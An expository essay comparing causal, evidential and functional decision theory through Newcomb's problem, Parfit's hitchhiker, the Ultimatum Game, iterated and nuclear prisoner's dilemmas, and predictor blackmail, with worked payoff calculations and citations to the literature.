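# Logical Precommitment, Threats and Causal Decision Theory

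## Three decision theories and the games that separate them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its two leading theories are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A CDT agent picks the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value, while an EDT agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. The two nearly always agree in everyday choices. Problems arise when someone else predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction, as often happens in bargaining and blackmail. For example, a buyer has little reason to offer more than the seller's minimum if he knows she will take any price above it, and a blackmailer has a strong reason to make a threat if he knows the target will pay.

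Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory* because they thought CDT and EDT agents do needlessly badly in such cases. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output with the best results across every place where somebody runs or predicts that function. An FDT agent will keep promises and stand by refusals that a CDT agent would drop, even without a binding contract. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes it more rational or merely better off.

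### One formula, three readings

All three are expected utility theories. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome (Yudkowsky and Soares simply use dollars), and the expected utility of an act is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In their notation the agent performs the act *a* with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{EU}(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot U(o_j)$$

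The *o*ⱼ are the possible outcomes, *U* gives the utility of each, and *x* is what the agent has observed so far. *P*(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ; *x*) is the probability that *o*ⱼ comes about in the hypothetical case where the agent, having observed *x*, does *a*. The dispute is about the hooked arrow, because the agent will do only one thing, so most of these cases are imaginary, and the formula doesn't specify how to imagine them.

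The Arbital wiki page *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* illustrates the choice with the Kennedy assassination. If you learn that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, you conclude that somebody else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. If you instead imagine that Oswald had stayed at home that day, you conclude that Kennedy would probably have lived. In the first case you revise your beliefs about the actual world, whereas in the second you imagine one event changed and work out what would have followed.

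EDT treats the agent's own act as news:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{Obs}=x,\ \mathrm{Act}=a)$$

Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution over everything relevant to the problem, *V* is the utility of the outcome, 𝔼 is the expectation under *P*, and "argmax" gives the act that maximizes the expression after it. The vertical bar denotes ordinary conditioning. The agent supposes it has learned that it did *a*, updates on that as it would on any other evidence, and then calculates the expected utility.

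CDT replaces the news with an intervention:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x)$$

*G* is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator sets a variable by hand, recomputes everything downstream of it along the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged. In one of Pearl's examples, the season affects both the rain and a garden sprinkler, and either of them wets the pavement. You learn something about the season if you see the sprinkler running, but not if you switch it on yourself, although the pavement gets wet either way.

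FDT keeps the do-operator and moves it:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

The expression inside the do-operator is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for the output of the FDT procedure on these inputs, and the underlining marks the inputs as part of the variable's name. The self-reference causes no problem because an agent can have a name for its own answer before it knows the answer. The graph *G* now needs arrows for logical as well as causal dependence. A CDT agent conditions on the observation *x*, while an FDT agent uses it only to find the right variable to set.

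Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three formulas give the same answer whenever the act's causal effects account for all of its correlations with the rest of the world. Separating the formulas therefore requires a case where some correlation has another source.

### Newcomb's problem and subjunctive dependence

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time filled the boxes and left before the agent chose. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

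An EDT agent treats one-boxing as evidence that box B is full. Conditional on one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected value is $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is there with probability 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

The CDT agent reasons that its choice has no causal effect on the contents of box B. Let *p* be the probability that box B is full. Intervening on the choice does not change *p*, so the expected payoff is *p* × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and exactly $1,000 more for two-boxing, whatever the value of *p*. The agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this choice and leaves box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

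An FDT agent gets the same figures as the EDT agent, but by different reasoning. When it sets the output of its decision procedure to "one box", its model changes both its own action and the predictor's conclusion about what that procedure would output. The agent links the two because a competent forecast of a procedure must match the procedure's output, not because it thinks its action retroactively fills the box. Imagining a different choice with the same forecast therefore means imagining that the predictor made an error.

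Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it holds between two things when both reflect the same computation. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too. The small chance of a fault weakens the link without breaking it. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, since buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. Levinstein and Soares (2020) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that several implementations of one function give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons.

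The pink calculators show that FDT differs from EDT in more than notation. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers therefore die more often, so an EDT agent using the simple formula above abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining cannot remove a lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion is not a prediction of anyone's reasoning. Defenders of EDT have replies to this case, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it so confused that philosophers should drop it, but it shows which correlations each agent takes into account.

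This approach leaves FDT with an unsolved problem. A given function returns a given output by logical necessity, so an FDT agent that asks "what if my procedure returned something else?" is asking about an impossibility, like asking how the world would look if 6288 plus 1048 equaled 3159. Pearl worked out how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for a graph of logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also acknowledges that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms count as similar. The missing theory matters a good deal when two people deal with each other face to face, but hardly at all in the stock puzzles, because their descriptions stipulate who predicts whom and how well.

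### Parfit's hitchhiker

EDT and FDT agents both do well in Newcomb's problem, but CDT and EDT agents both do badly in a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift into the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and give it to her. She can't enforce this once they arrive, but she can tell lies from honest promises with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

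Suppose the agent has reached the city. A CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying would cause it to lose $1,000 and would cause nothing else it cares about. An EDT agent also refuses. It considers what its acts reveal, but it has already conditioned on being in the city, so no act can tell it anything more about whether it got there. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* points out that if the agent watches itself refuse, it will conclude that the driver misread its face. Both agents can work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there 99 times in 100.

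At the cash machine, the FDT agent sets a variable, which is the output of its decision procedure on the observation "I am in the city". The driver's forecast depends on the same variable. If the output is "pay", the driver predicts this correctly with probability 0.99 and the agent gets a rescue worth $1,000,000 less the $1,000 fare, so the expected value is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If the output is "refuse", the agent reaches the city only if the driver makes a mistake, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The agent therefore pays. Oddly, although it is already safe in the city, it evaluates refusal by considering a world in which it probably died in the desert. That world stays in the comparison because FDT uses the observation only to select which variable to set.

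Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the payoffs for Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, which they regard as precisely equivalent to the desert case. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full. CDT and EDT agents who see a full box take both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts their expected winnings at $11,000, against $990,010 for an agent that would leave the $1,000. The difference is $979,010, exactly the same as in the desert case. Many people nonetheless feel that one should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason to distrust such intuitions, and suggest that the intuition to pay the driver comes partly from gratitude.

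### Choosing a policy

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, and it helps to know which one makes the agent pay the driver. MacDermott and colleagues separate the appeal to logical dependence from what they call updatelessness, which means the agent selects a whole decision rule without conditioning on its observations. They ask how a CDT agent would behave if it adopted only updatelessness, and compare the results across the transparent and ordinary Newcomb problems and a twin prisoner's dilemma. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its exact copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

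| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT gives up the $1,000 in the transparent case, and by the same reasoning it pays the driver. Updatelessness is enough for both results. The agent needs logical dependence only in the twin case, because no physical cause links the twin's choice to its own. One can therefore accept much of what FDT's defenders say about promises and refusals in bargaining without accepting their unfinished account of logical counterfactuals.

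A policy is a full plan that specifies the agent's act for each thing it might observe. A policy that others can foresee can also be called the agent's disposition. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before any observation, and keeps to it whatever it then observes. Yudkowsky's *Updateless decision theories* contrasts this with the usual procedure, in which an agent first updates its beliefs on what it observes and then picks an act. Despite the name, an updateless agent still responds to evidence, because its policy may assign different acts to different observations.

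FDT belongs to a wider family, the logical decision theories (LDT). The definition in Arbital's *Logical decision theories* is short: "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov's updateless decision theory is another member, and itself comes in versions. The first iterates over acts and the next over policies, according to Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*. Arbital gives a general formula for an LDT agent:

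$$\mathsf{Q}(s)=\Big(\underset{\pi\in\Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{i} U(o_i)\cdot P(\ulcorner \mathsf{Q}=\pi\urcorner \triangleright o_i)\Big)(s)$$

Q is the entire calculation the agent is now running, *s* is its sensory input, and Π is the set of available policies π. The corner brackets enclose the proposition that Q outputs π, and the triangle means "supposing this as a logical fact". The agent searches for the best policy inside the large brackets without using *s*, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for *s*. Like FDT's graph, the triangle is not fully specified, and Arbital admits that it still has no general definition.

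Arbital's introduction for philosophers gives this same formula for FDT, but the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper selects a single act. They say in a footnote that they prefer the version that selects a policy and left it out to keep the explanation simple. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. Bargaining involves several agents, so the policy version is the relevant one there.

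### The Ultimatum Game

The simplest model of bargaining is the Ultimatum Game. An experimenter puts up $10, and one player, the Proposer, offers a split in whole dollars. If the other player, the Responder, accepts, each gets the share on offer. If she refuses, both get nothing. They play once, anonymously, and never meet again.

The game models any deal where neither side can go elsewhere. Arbital gives the example of a town with only one used car for sale and only one buyer. The seller values the car at $5,000 and the buyer values it at $8,000, so any price in between leaves both better off, and the price determines how they divide the $3,000 gain. A buyer who will not go above $5,300 is offering the seller $300 of that gain, in effect $1 out of $10.

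Economists solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last move, which is the Responder's. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts any offer of $1 or more, because refusing brings her nothing. The Proposer knows this, and each extra dollar he offers is a dollar lost to him, so he offers $1 and keeps $9. At $0 she would be indifferent, so the textbook answer stops at the smallest offer she strictly prefers to nothing. CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives the same solution for a pot of $100, where the Proposer offers one dollar because a purely self-interested Responder takes any positive offer.

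This is CDT applied twice. EDT gives the same result, as Alignment Forum's *Ultimatum Game* explains, because once the Responder sees the $1, her reply is no longer evidence about which offer she will get. An updateless LDT Responder instead chooses among 512 policies, each of which specifies an answer to every offer from $1 to $9. A Proposer who can predict her will fit his offer to her policy, so she may do better with one that rejects some offers.

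Other outcomes of the game are also stable in a weaker sense. In *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, a lecture from 2000, the game theorist Shmuel Zamir notes that every split is a Nash equilibrium outcome, meaning that some pair of strategies leads to it and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the Responder plans to refuse anything under $6 and the Proposer offers $6. He would get nothing if he offered less and keep less if he offered more, and she can't do better than accept the $6. Backward induction eliminates this equilibrium because her plan would have her refuse $1 and get nothing if he offered it, even though he never does in equilibrium. Game theorists therefore require subgame perfection, under which each player's strategy must remain the best one from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

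That demand is also the usual test for threats. A threat is, roughly, an announced or predictable response that would harm both the target and the threatener, and is meant to change what the target does. It is credible if the threatener would still choose to carry it out when the time came. By that test, a CDT Responder who announces that she will refuse $1 is bluffing, and the Proposer can ignore her. But what a Responder would choose then depends on how she makes decisions. Backward induction assumes that at each point a player compares only the consequences still to come. An updateless agent does not reason that way, and a Proposer who knows this has to take the same announcement seriously.

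### Precommitment without a device

People who want others to believe they will refuse an offer usually change their own payoffs. The post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes a Responder who, facing a pot of $100, promises a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99. A CDT agent who has made this promise will refuse $50, because accepting would lose her $9,950. Paying for a binding commitment like this is consistent with CDT, provided the agent can do it in time.

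Logical precommitment does not change the payoffs. An agent is logically precommitted to a policy when it is predictably bound to that policy by its own decision procedure, without a contract, a stake held by a friend or a machine. The hitchhiker who pays is an example. Nothing at the cash machine penalises refusal, and the agent pays because its procedure returns "pay" in that situation and the driver could tell that it would. MacDermott and colleagues observe that the agent need not have resolved anything beforehand. It can find itself in the problem, realise what it would have wished to bind itself to, and act on that. An accurate predictor will have foreseen this.

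Calling such an agent precommitted does not settle whether it is rational. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts nearly all of FDT's practical advice but concedes that paying at the cash machine, considered as a choice, is irrational. It derives the advice from a single general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Yudkowsky and Soares think that paying is the rational act. Both views describe the same behaviour, so a driver deciding whether to stop has no reason to care which is right.

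The driver does have to know what the hitchhiker will do. Unlike a contract, which can be shown to anyone, a disposition is visible only to someone who can read faces, inspect source code or reason well about how the other party thinks. Arbital acknowledges that public, old-fashioned commitments are still useful because real people are often unsure what procedure the other side is running. If a Proposer doesn't know that an agent would refuse $1 on principle, the agent gets the same $1 offer as everyone else and turns it down.

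## How threshold rejection takes most of the gain from a causal decision theorist

A Responder can gain by refusing $1 on principle if the Proposer can work out her policy before he makes his offer. Suppose the Proposer is a CDT agent, the Responder is an updateless LDT agent, and each knows exactly how the other decides. The Responder then gets $9 of the $10 and the Proposer gets $1, the reverse of the textbook solution.

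### How the offer reaches $9

In the example on LessWrong's wiki page *Ultimatum Game*, the Proposer simulates the Responder at every offer from $1 to $9 and finds that she accepts only $9. That offer leaves him with $1, and any lower offer leaves him with nothing. He therefore offers $9, and he needn't care about fairness or believe that her policy is sensible to do so.

In the page's example, the Responder looks for a policy that provably brings her a given sum, starting with the largest. She finds none for $10, because no offer gives her the whole pot, and even if one did, a Proposer left with nothing would have no reason to prefer a deal to no deal. She then finds a proof that "reject any offer below $9" leads him to offer $9, so she stops searching. Refusing every offer below a fixed amount is called threshold rejection.

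We can check the result by counting the Responder's 512 policies. A Proposer who foresees all her answers will make the cheapest offer she accepts, so her payoff depends only on the lowest offer her policy accepts. Half of the policies, 256 of them, accept $1 and therefore earn $1. Another 128 refuse $1 but accept $2, and the number keeps halving until only one policy, which accepts $9 and nothing else, earns her $9. The one remaining policy refuses everything. If the Responder is the seller in the used-car example and has the policy that earns $9, the buyer pays $7,700, which gives the seller $2,700 of the $3,000 gain.

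With the roles reversed, an LDT Proposer looks for an action that brings him $10, finds none, and looks for one that brings him $9. He proves that a CDT Responder will accept $1, so he offers $1 and she takes it. This outcome doesn't depend on the Proposer using LDT, since a CDT Proposer would have made the same offer.

| Proposer | Responder | Offer | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | CDT or EDT | $1 | $9 |
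| CDT or EDT | LDT | $9 | $1 |
| LDT | CDT or EDT | $1 | $9 |

Two CDT agents who play each other once in each seat therefore take home $10 apiece. A CDT agent who plays an LDT agent once in each seat takes home only $2 of the $20. The whole difference comes from the game in which the CDT agent is the Proposer, which textbooks treat as the stronger seat. The table leaves out games between two LDT agents because each could try to hold out against the other, and nobody has derived what they would do. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game without seats, in which both players name a sum at the same time and get what they named if the total is no more than $10. Its LDT agent names $9 against a CDT agent, who gets $1.

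EDT agents do no better than CDT agents in either role. An EDT Responder accepts $1, as a CDT Responder does, because she has already seen the offer. An EDT Proposer considers what he would expect to receive if he learned that he had offered, say, $5. He has already simulated the Responder and knows that she refuses $5, and learning his own offer wouldn't change that belief. He expects to receive nothing from any offer below $9, so he also offers $9.

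### What each side has to know

The exploitation works only if the Proposer can predict the Responder's policy and the Responder knows that he can. If he can't predict it, he offers $1. An LDT Responder who knows this accepts the dollar, because no policy of hers would have changed the offer. If he can predict it but she doesn't suspect that he can, she has no reason to adopt a threshold, so she decides to accept any offer. He predicts this and offers $1.

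She doesn't need to be certain that he can read her policy, though. Suppose she thinks he can read it perfectly with probability *r*, and that otherwise he will offer $1. A $9 threshold gets her $9 if he can read it and nothing if he can't, so its expected value is $9*r*. Accepting every offer gets her $1, so the threshold is better whenever *r* is above 1/9.

Being able to predict another player can be a disadvantage. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn her move before choosing his own. They assume that he always makes his best reply to what he learns, as a CDT agent would. They show that if simulation has a negative cost, meaning that somebody pays him to do it, he always simulates, and she becomes the "Stackelberg leader", the standard term for a player who commits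 first while the other sees the commitment and adapts to it.

Leading can be worth a lot, as one of their examples shows. The simulator chooses the row, and his payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for her whatever he does. He replies with Down and gets 2 while she gets 1. If somebody pays him to simulate her, she chooses Right instead. He sees this and chooses Up, because 1 is better than 0, and now she gets 2 and he gets 1. He could have declined to simulate her, but he reasons that whatever she has chosen, he does better by taking the payment and looking. If simulation is free but he isn't paid for it, the old outcome remains as one of two equilibria. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that cheap simulation can make both players better off where lack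 of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, and they note that Parfit's hitchhiker is roughly this kind of problem. The driver's skill at reading faces saves the hitchhiker's life and earns the driver $1,000, whereas a Proposer with the same skill loses $8 because of it.

The player being simulated in these games needn't be an LDT agent, but the method works only if she can't tell a simulation from the real game. The paper also warns that she might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. A CDT Responder would like to do something similar, refusing low offers in the simulation but accepting them in reality. An LDT Responder doesn't need this trick because she would refuse the real offer too.

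Economists have reached a similar result without reference to decision theory. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen 2007) models a population in which Responders have acceptance thresholds and Proposers have rules for using what they know about those thresholds. Responders get a larger share when Proposers are more likely to get correct information about thresholds and when they pay less for it. In the experiment reported in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan 2007), Proposers could find out for free the smallest offer their Responder would accept. In theory, they should look and then offer exactly that amount, which gives the Responder most of the money. More Proposers looked as the experiment went on.

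Human Responders also seem to understand the advantage, up to a point. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let subjects make credible commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders used this option, though less than theory predicts. The experimenters made the commitments binding, so the result is evidence about the value of a credible refusal, not about whether people can make one by reasoning alone.

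### A Proposer who is unsure whom he faces

Real Proposers rarely know a stranger's policy, so it is useful to work out how much doubt the mechanism can stand. The following calculation uses only the rules of the game. Suppose a CDT Proposer gives probability *p* to facing a Responder with a threshold of *t* dollars, and otherwise expects one who takes anything. Only two offers are worth considering. He can offer *t*, which everybody accepts, and keep 10 − *t* for certain. Or he can gamble on $1, which brings him $9 with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise. An offer between the two would win over nobody who refuses $1, and he would keep less. He therefore yields to the threshold only when

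$$10 - t \;\ge\; 9(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \;\ge\; \frac{t-1}{9}.$$

| Threshold | Proposer keeps if he yields | Lowest *p* at which he yields |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $8 | 1/9 (11%) |
| $3 | $7 | 2/9 (22%) |
| $5 | $5 | 4/9 (44%) |
| $7 | $3 | 6/9 (67%) |
| $9 | $1 | 8/9 (89%) |

He is indifferent at the exact figures in the last column and strictly prefers to yield above them. If the Responder wants $9, he must be almost 90% sure that she will reject a lower offer, but if she wants an even split, less than 50% certainty is enough. He must be surer when she demands more because he then has less to lose by gambling.

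The best threshold therefore depends on how well known the policy is. At *p* = 0.6, the formula allows thresholds up to $6.40, so the most a Responder can get in whole dollars is $6. If she and everyone like her rejected anything below $9, the Proposer would offer $1 and she would get nothing, while a CDT Responder in her place would get the dollar. LessWrong's wiki page makes the related point that a Proposer may make low offers to everybody in the hope of meeting a "dove", an agent that accepts them.

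The doves do at least as well as the threshold Responders. If the Proposer can't tell the two kinds apart and yields, he offers *t* to both. If he doesn't yield, the doves get $1 and the others get nothing. A Responder in this population who asks only what her own refusal would cause therefore finds no reason to refuse. An LDT agent reasons that the other threshold Responders are running much the same procedure as she is, and that their combined numbers determine *p*. If they all dropped the threshold, the Proposer would go back to offering everybody $1. This argument requires logical dependence between the Responders, whereas updatelessness is enough when the Proposer can read her individual policy.

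### Two rounds out of three

The Ultimatum Game is played once, but the same pressure works in repeated games. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent and an LDT agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. Every round pays each agent $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

The LDT agent's policy is to cooperate in two of every three rounds as long as the CDT agent cooperates in all of them. If the CDT agent ever defects, the LDT agent will defect in every round from then on. The CDT agent can foresee that over three rounds it will get 2 + 2 + 0 = $4 if it goes along and 1 + 1 + 1 = $3 if it doesn't. So it goes along, and the LDT agent gets 2 + 2 + 3 = $7.

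Full cooperation would have earned them $6 each. By making its demand, the LDT agent reduces their joint earnings from $12 to $11 but raises its own by $1. It could demand more over a longer cycle. If the LDT agent cooperates in a fraction *f* of the rounds, the CDT agent averages 2*f* dollars a round, which beats the $1 from mutual defection as long as *f* is above one half. Cooperating in four rounds out of seven would give the CDT agent $8, compared with $7 from mutual defection, and would give the LDT agent $17.

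These figures assume that a dollar in a later round is worth the same as a dollar now, and that the game will go on for a long time. Otherwise the CDT agent might prefer to defect at a good moment and accept the consequences. The best moment for it to defect is the second of the two rounds in which the LDT agent cooperates, because it then gets $3 instead of $2 and avoids the coming round in which it would get nothing. If each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another, the arrangement holds only when that chance is at least about 83%.

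Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a subtler version that needs no announcement or large punishment. Their payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. One of their strategies cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being the only one to cooperate, 7/26 after being the only one to defect, and never after mutual defection. Whatever the opponent does, the player using this strategy, the extortioner, gains three times as much above 1 as the opponent does in the long run. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns him about 1.91 a round and the extortioner about 3.73.

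An opponent who only adjusts his play to improve his own score will drift towards this outcome. He doesn't need to read anyone's source code, because he can learn from experience which moves raise his score. Press and Dyson contrast him with a player who realizes that the extortioner might change her strategy in response to his. That player faces an ultimatum game, and he can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. But if she has fixed her strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", refusing gains him nothing.

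A CDT agent can haggle well, because it takes into account that refusing today may cause a better offer tomorrow. Its weakness is against an opponent whose policy its refusals won't change. Human players are harder to extort. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human they met but earned less than the generous co-players did, because people withheld some cooperation even though it cost them money.

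### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

In both games so far, the CDT agent gets slightly more than it would have had without a deal. In Arbital's Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, it doesn't get even that small gain. The players meet only once, and each has a third button, Nuke. If either presses it, both lose $100. The CDT agent moves first, and the LDT agent sees its move before replying.

If both were CDT agents, the second would defect whatever the first had done, since that always pays a dollar more than cooperating and far more than Nuke. The first would foresee this and defect too, and with the payoffs of the repeated game each would get $1. The LDT agent instead searches over whole policies and settles on this one:

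- if the first player cooperates, defect
- if the first player defects, press Nuke
- if the first player presses Nuke, press Nuke.

The CDT agent simulates this policy and finds that it gets $0 if it cooperates and loses $100 if it does anything else. It therefore cooperates, and the LDT agent takes $3. Nobody presses Nuke, and the CDT agent ends up with $1 less than if it had met another CDT agent.

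Suppose the first mover gives probability *p* to facing this policy and otherwise expects a CDT agent, who will defect regardless. Cooperating brings $0 in either case. Defecting brings $1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses $100 with probability *p*, for an average of 1 − 101*p* dollars. The first mover therefore cooperates once *p* reaches 1/101, or about 1%. A $9 threshold works only if the first mover is almost 90% certain of facing it, but this policy needs much less certainty because defecting against it loses $100.

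The second mover needs to be far more confident than an LDT Responder that the other player will foresee its policy. If the policy goes unforeseen, the second mover has to blow up both players, while a Responder who refuses only forgoes a dollar. Let *r* be the chance that the first mover foresees the policy and cooperates, and suppose that a first mover who doesn't foresee it will defect. The policy is then worth 3*r* − 100(1 − *r*) dollars. Defecting is worth $1, so the policy is better only if *r* is above 101/103, or about 98%.

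### Why the CDT agent finds no mistake

A CDT agent that loses money in these games has calculated its options correctly. When the Proposer evaluates an offer of $5, he sets his offer to $5 in his causal model and recomputes everything downstream of it, including the Responder's answer and the resulting payoffs. He holds her policy constant because it doesn't change with the offer he happens to make. Arbital remarks that to a CDT agent an LDT agent is just "a weird sort of environmental object". The Proposer may think her policy foolish, but he still does best by making the offer that gets him $1, the most he can get from this Responder.

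His calculation, however, leaves out why her policy demands $9. She tested each policy against a model of him, and "reject any offer below $9" won because he would give in to it. Had he been predictably unwilling to offer more than $5, thresholds of $9, $8, $7 and $6 would have failed, and she would have settled on "reject any offer below $5". He doesn't count this effect of his compliance because, by the time he chooses an offer, nothing he does can cause her to have reasoned differently. The CDT Responder who accepts $1 is in the same position. She counts what refusing would cost her now, but not that the offer was $1 because she was ready to accept it.

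A CDT Proposer can understand this explanation and may wish he were known to be more stubborn. He will still offer $9, because this Responder would reject a lower offer and leave him with nothing instead of $1.

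## Blackmail by a predictor, and which theories pay

A blackmailer who can predict how her targets will respond threatens those she expects to pay and leaves the rest alone. An agent therefore receives a threat because it is willing to pay. In the standard example, Mechanical Blackmail, CDT and EDT agents both pay, while an FDT agent refuses unless the blackmailer predicts wrongly too often. In a related puzzle about a letter and some termites, only the EDT agent pays.

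### Mechanical Blackmail

The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), where the target is an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with smaller sums. In their version, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program, which also sends the agent a letter, only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving it. If the letter arrives, should the agent pay?

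The blackmailer no longer controls the program, so the agent can't hope that she is bluffing. But she has a strong reason to avoid agents who refuse. A payment brings her $1,000 and a refusal costs her $1,000,000, so blackmail is worth the risk only if the chance of payment is above 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%. The post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the same assumption in a ransomware case. An extortionist who encrypts a company's data and gets no ransom has wasted a hack and attracted the police, so he has a reason to leave companies alone if he expects them to refuse.

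A CDT agent with the letter in front of it takes the running program as given. Paying causes a loss of $1,000 and refusing a loss of $1,000,000, so it pays. Like the Proposer who offers $9, it does not consider that its own compliance invited the demand.

An EDT agent also pays. It conditions on the letter, which makes it certain that the program is running. Learning that it had paid would then mean a loss of $1,000, and learning that it had refused would mean a loss of $1,000,000. (If the predictor is perfect, nobody ever refuses after getting the letter, and the agent can't condition on an event of probability zero. Even the smallest chance of error removes this difficulty.) The blackmailer can work this out in advance, so she starts the program, and both agents end up $1,000 poorer than an agent known to refuse.

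Yudkowsky and Soares draw the FDT agent's model as a graph. One variable stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it has received the letter, and another for the output when it has received nothing. An arrow runs from the "letter" variable to the blackmailer's decision, because she predicts that output before she acts. If she starts the program, the agent acts on its "letter" output, and otherwise it acts on its "no letter" output. When the agent opens the letter, it sets the "letter" variable, which affects both its own act and her decision.

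If the agent sets the variable to "pay", the blackmailer almost certainly starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If the agent sets it to "refuse", the program would be ruinous once started, but the blackmailer almost certainly never starts it. The agent refuses because the expected loss is $1,000 from paying and almost nothing from refusing.

The agent refuses to pay even after the letter has arrived, just as it pays the driver even after it is safe in the city. It also doesn't want to switch to CDT and pay just this once, because it reckons that a procedure that allowed such exceptions would be one that pays, and blackmailers would foresee that. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers refusal at this point plainly irrational, even though a reputation for refusing may be useful.

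If the predictor is perfect, an FDT agent never has to carry out its refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add a small chance of error. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009 and always recognizes a payer. Out of 10,000 refusers, nine get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for an average loss of $900 per refuser. Every payer gets the letter and loses $1,000. Refusing is still slightly better on average, so the FDT agent refuses even when it can infer from the letter that it is one of the nine.

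### When refusing is the better policy

We can turn this comparison into a general condition. Let *D* be the damage and *d* the demand. Let *u* be the chance that the blackmailer strikes whatever the agent's policy, and *v* the extra chance that she strikes if the agent is a payer. A refuser loses *uD* on average, and a payer loses (*u* + *v*)*d*. Refusing is the better policy when

$$uD < (u+v)\,d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{u}{u+v} < \frac{d}{D}.$$

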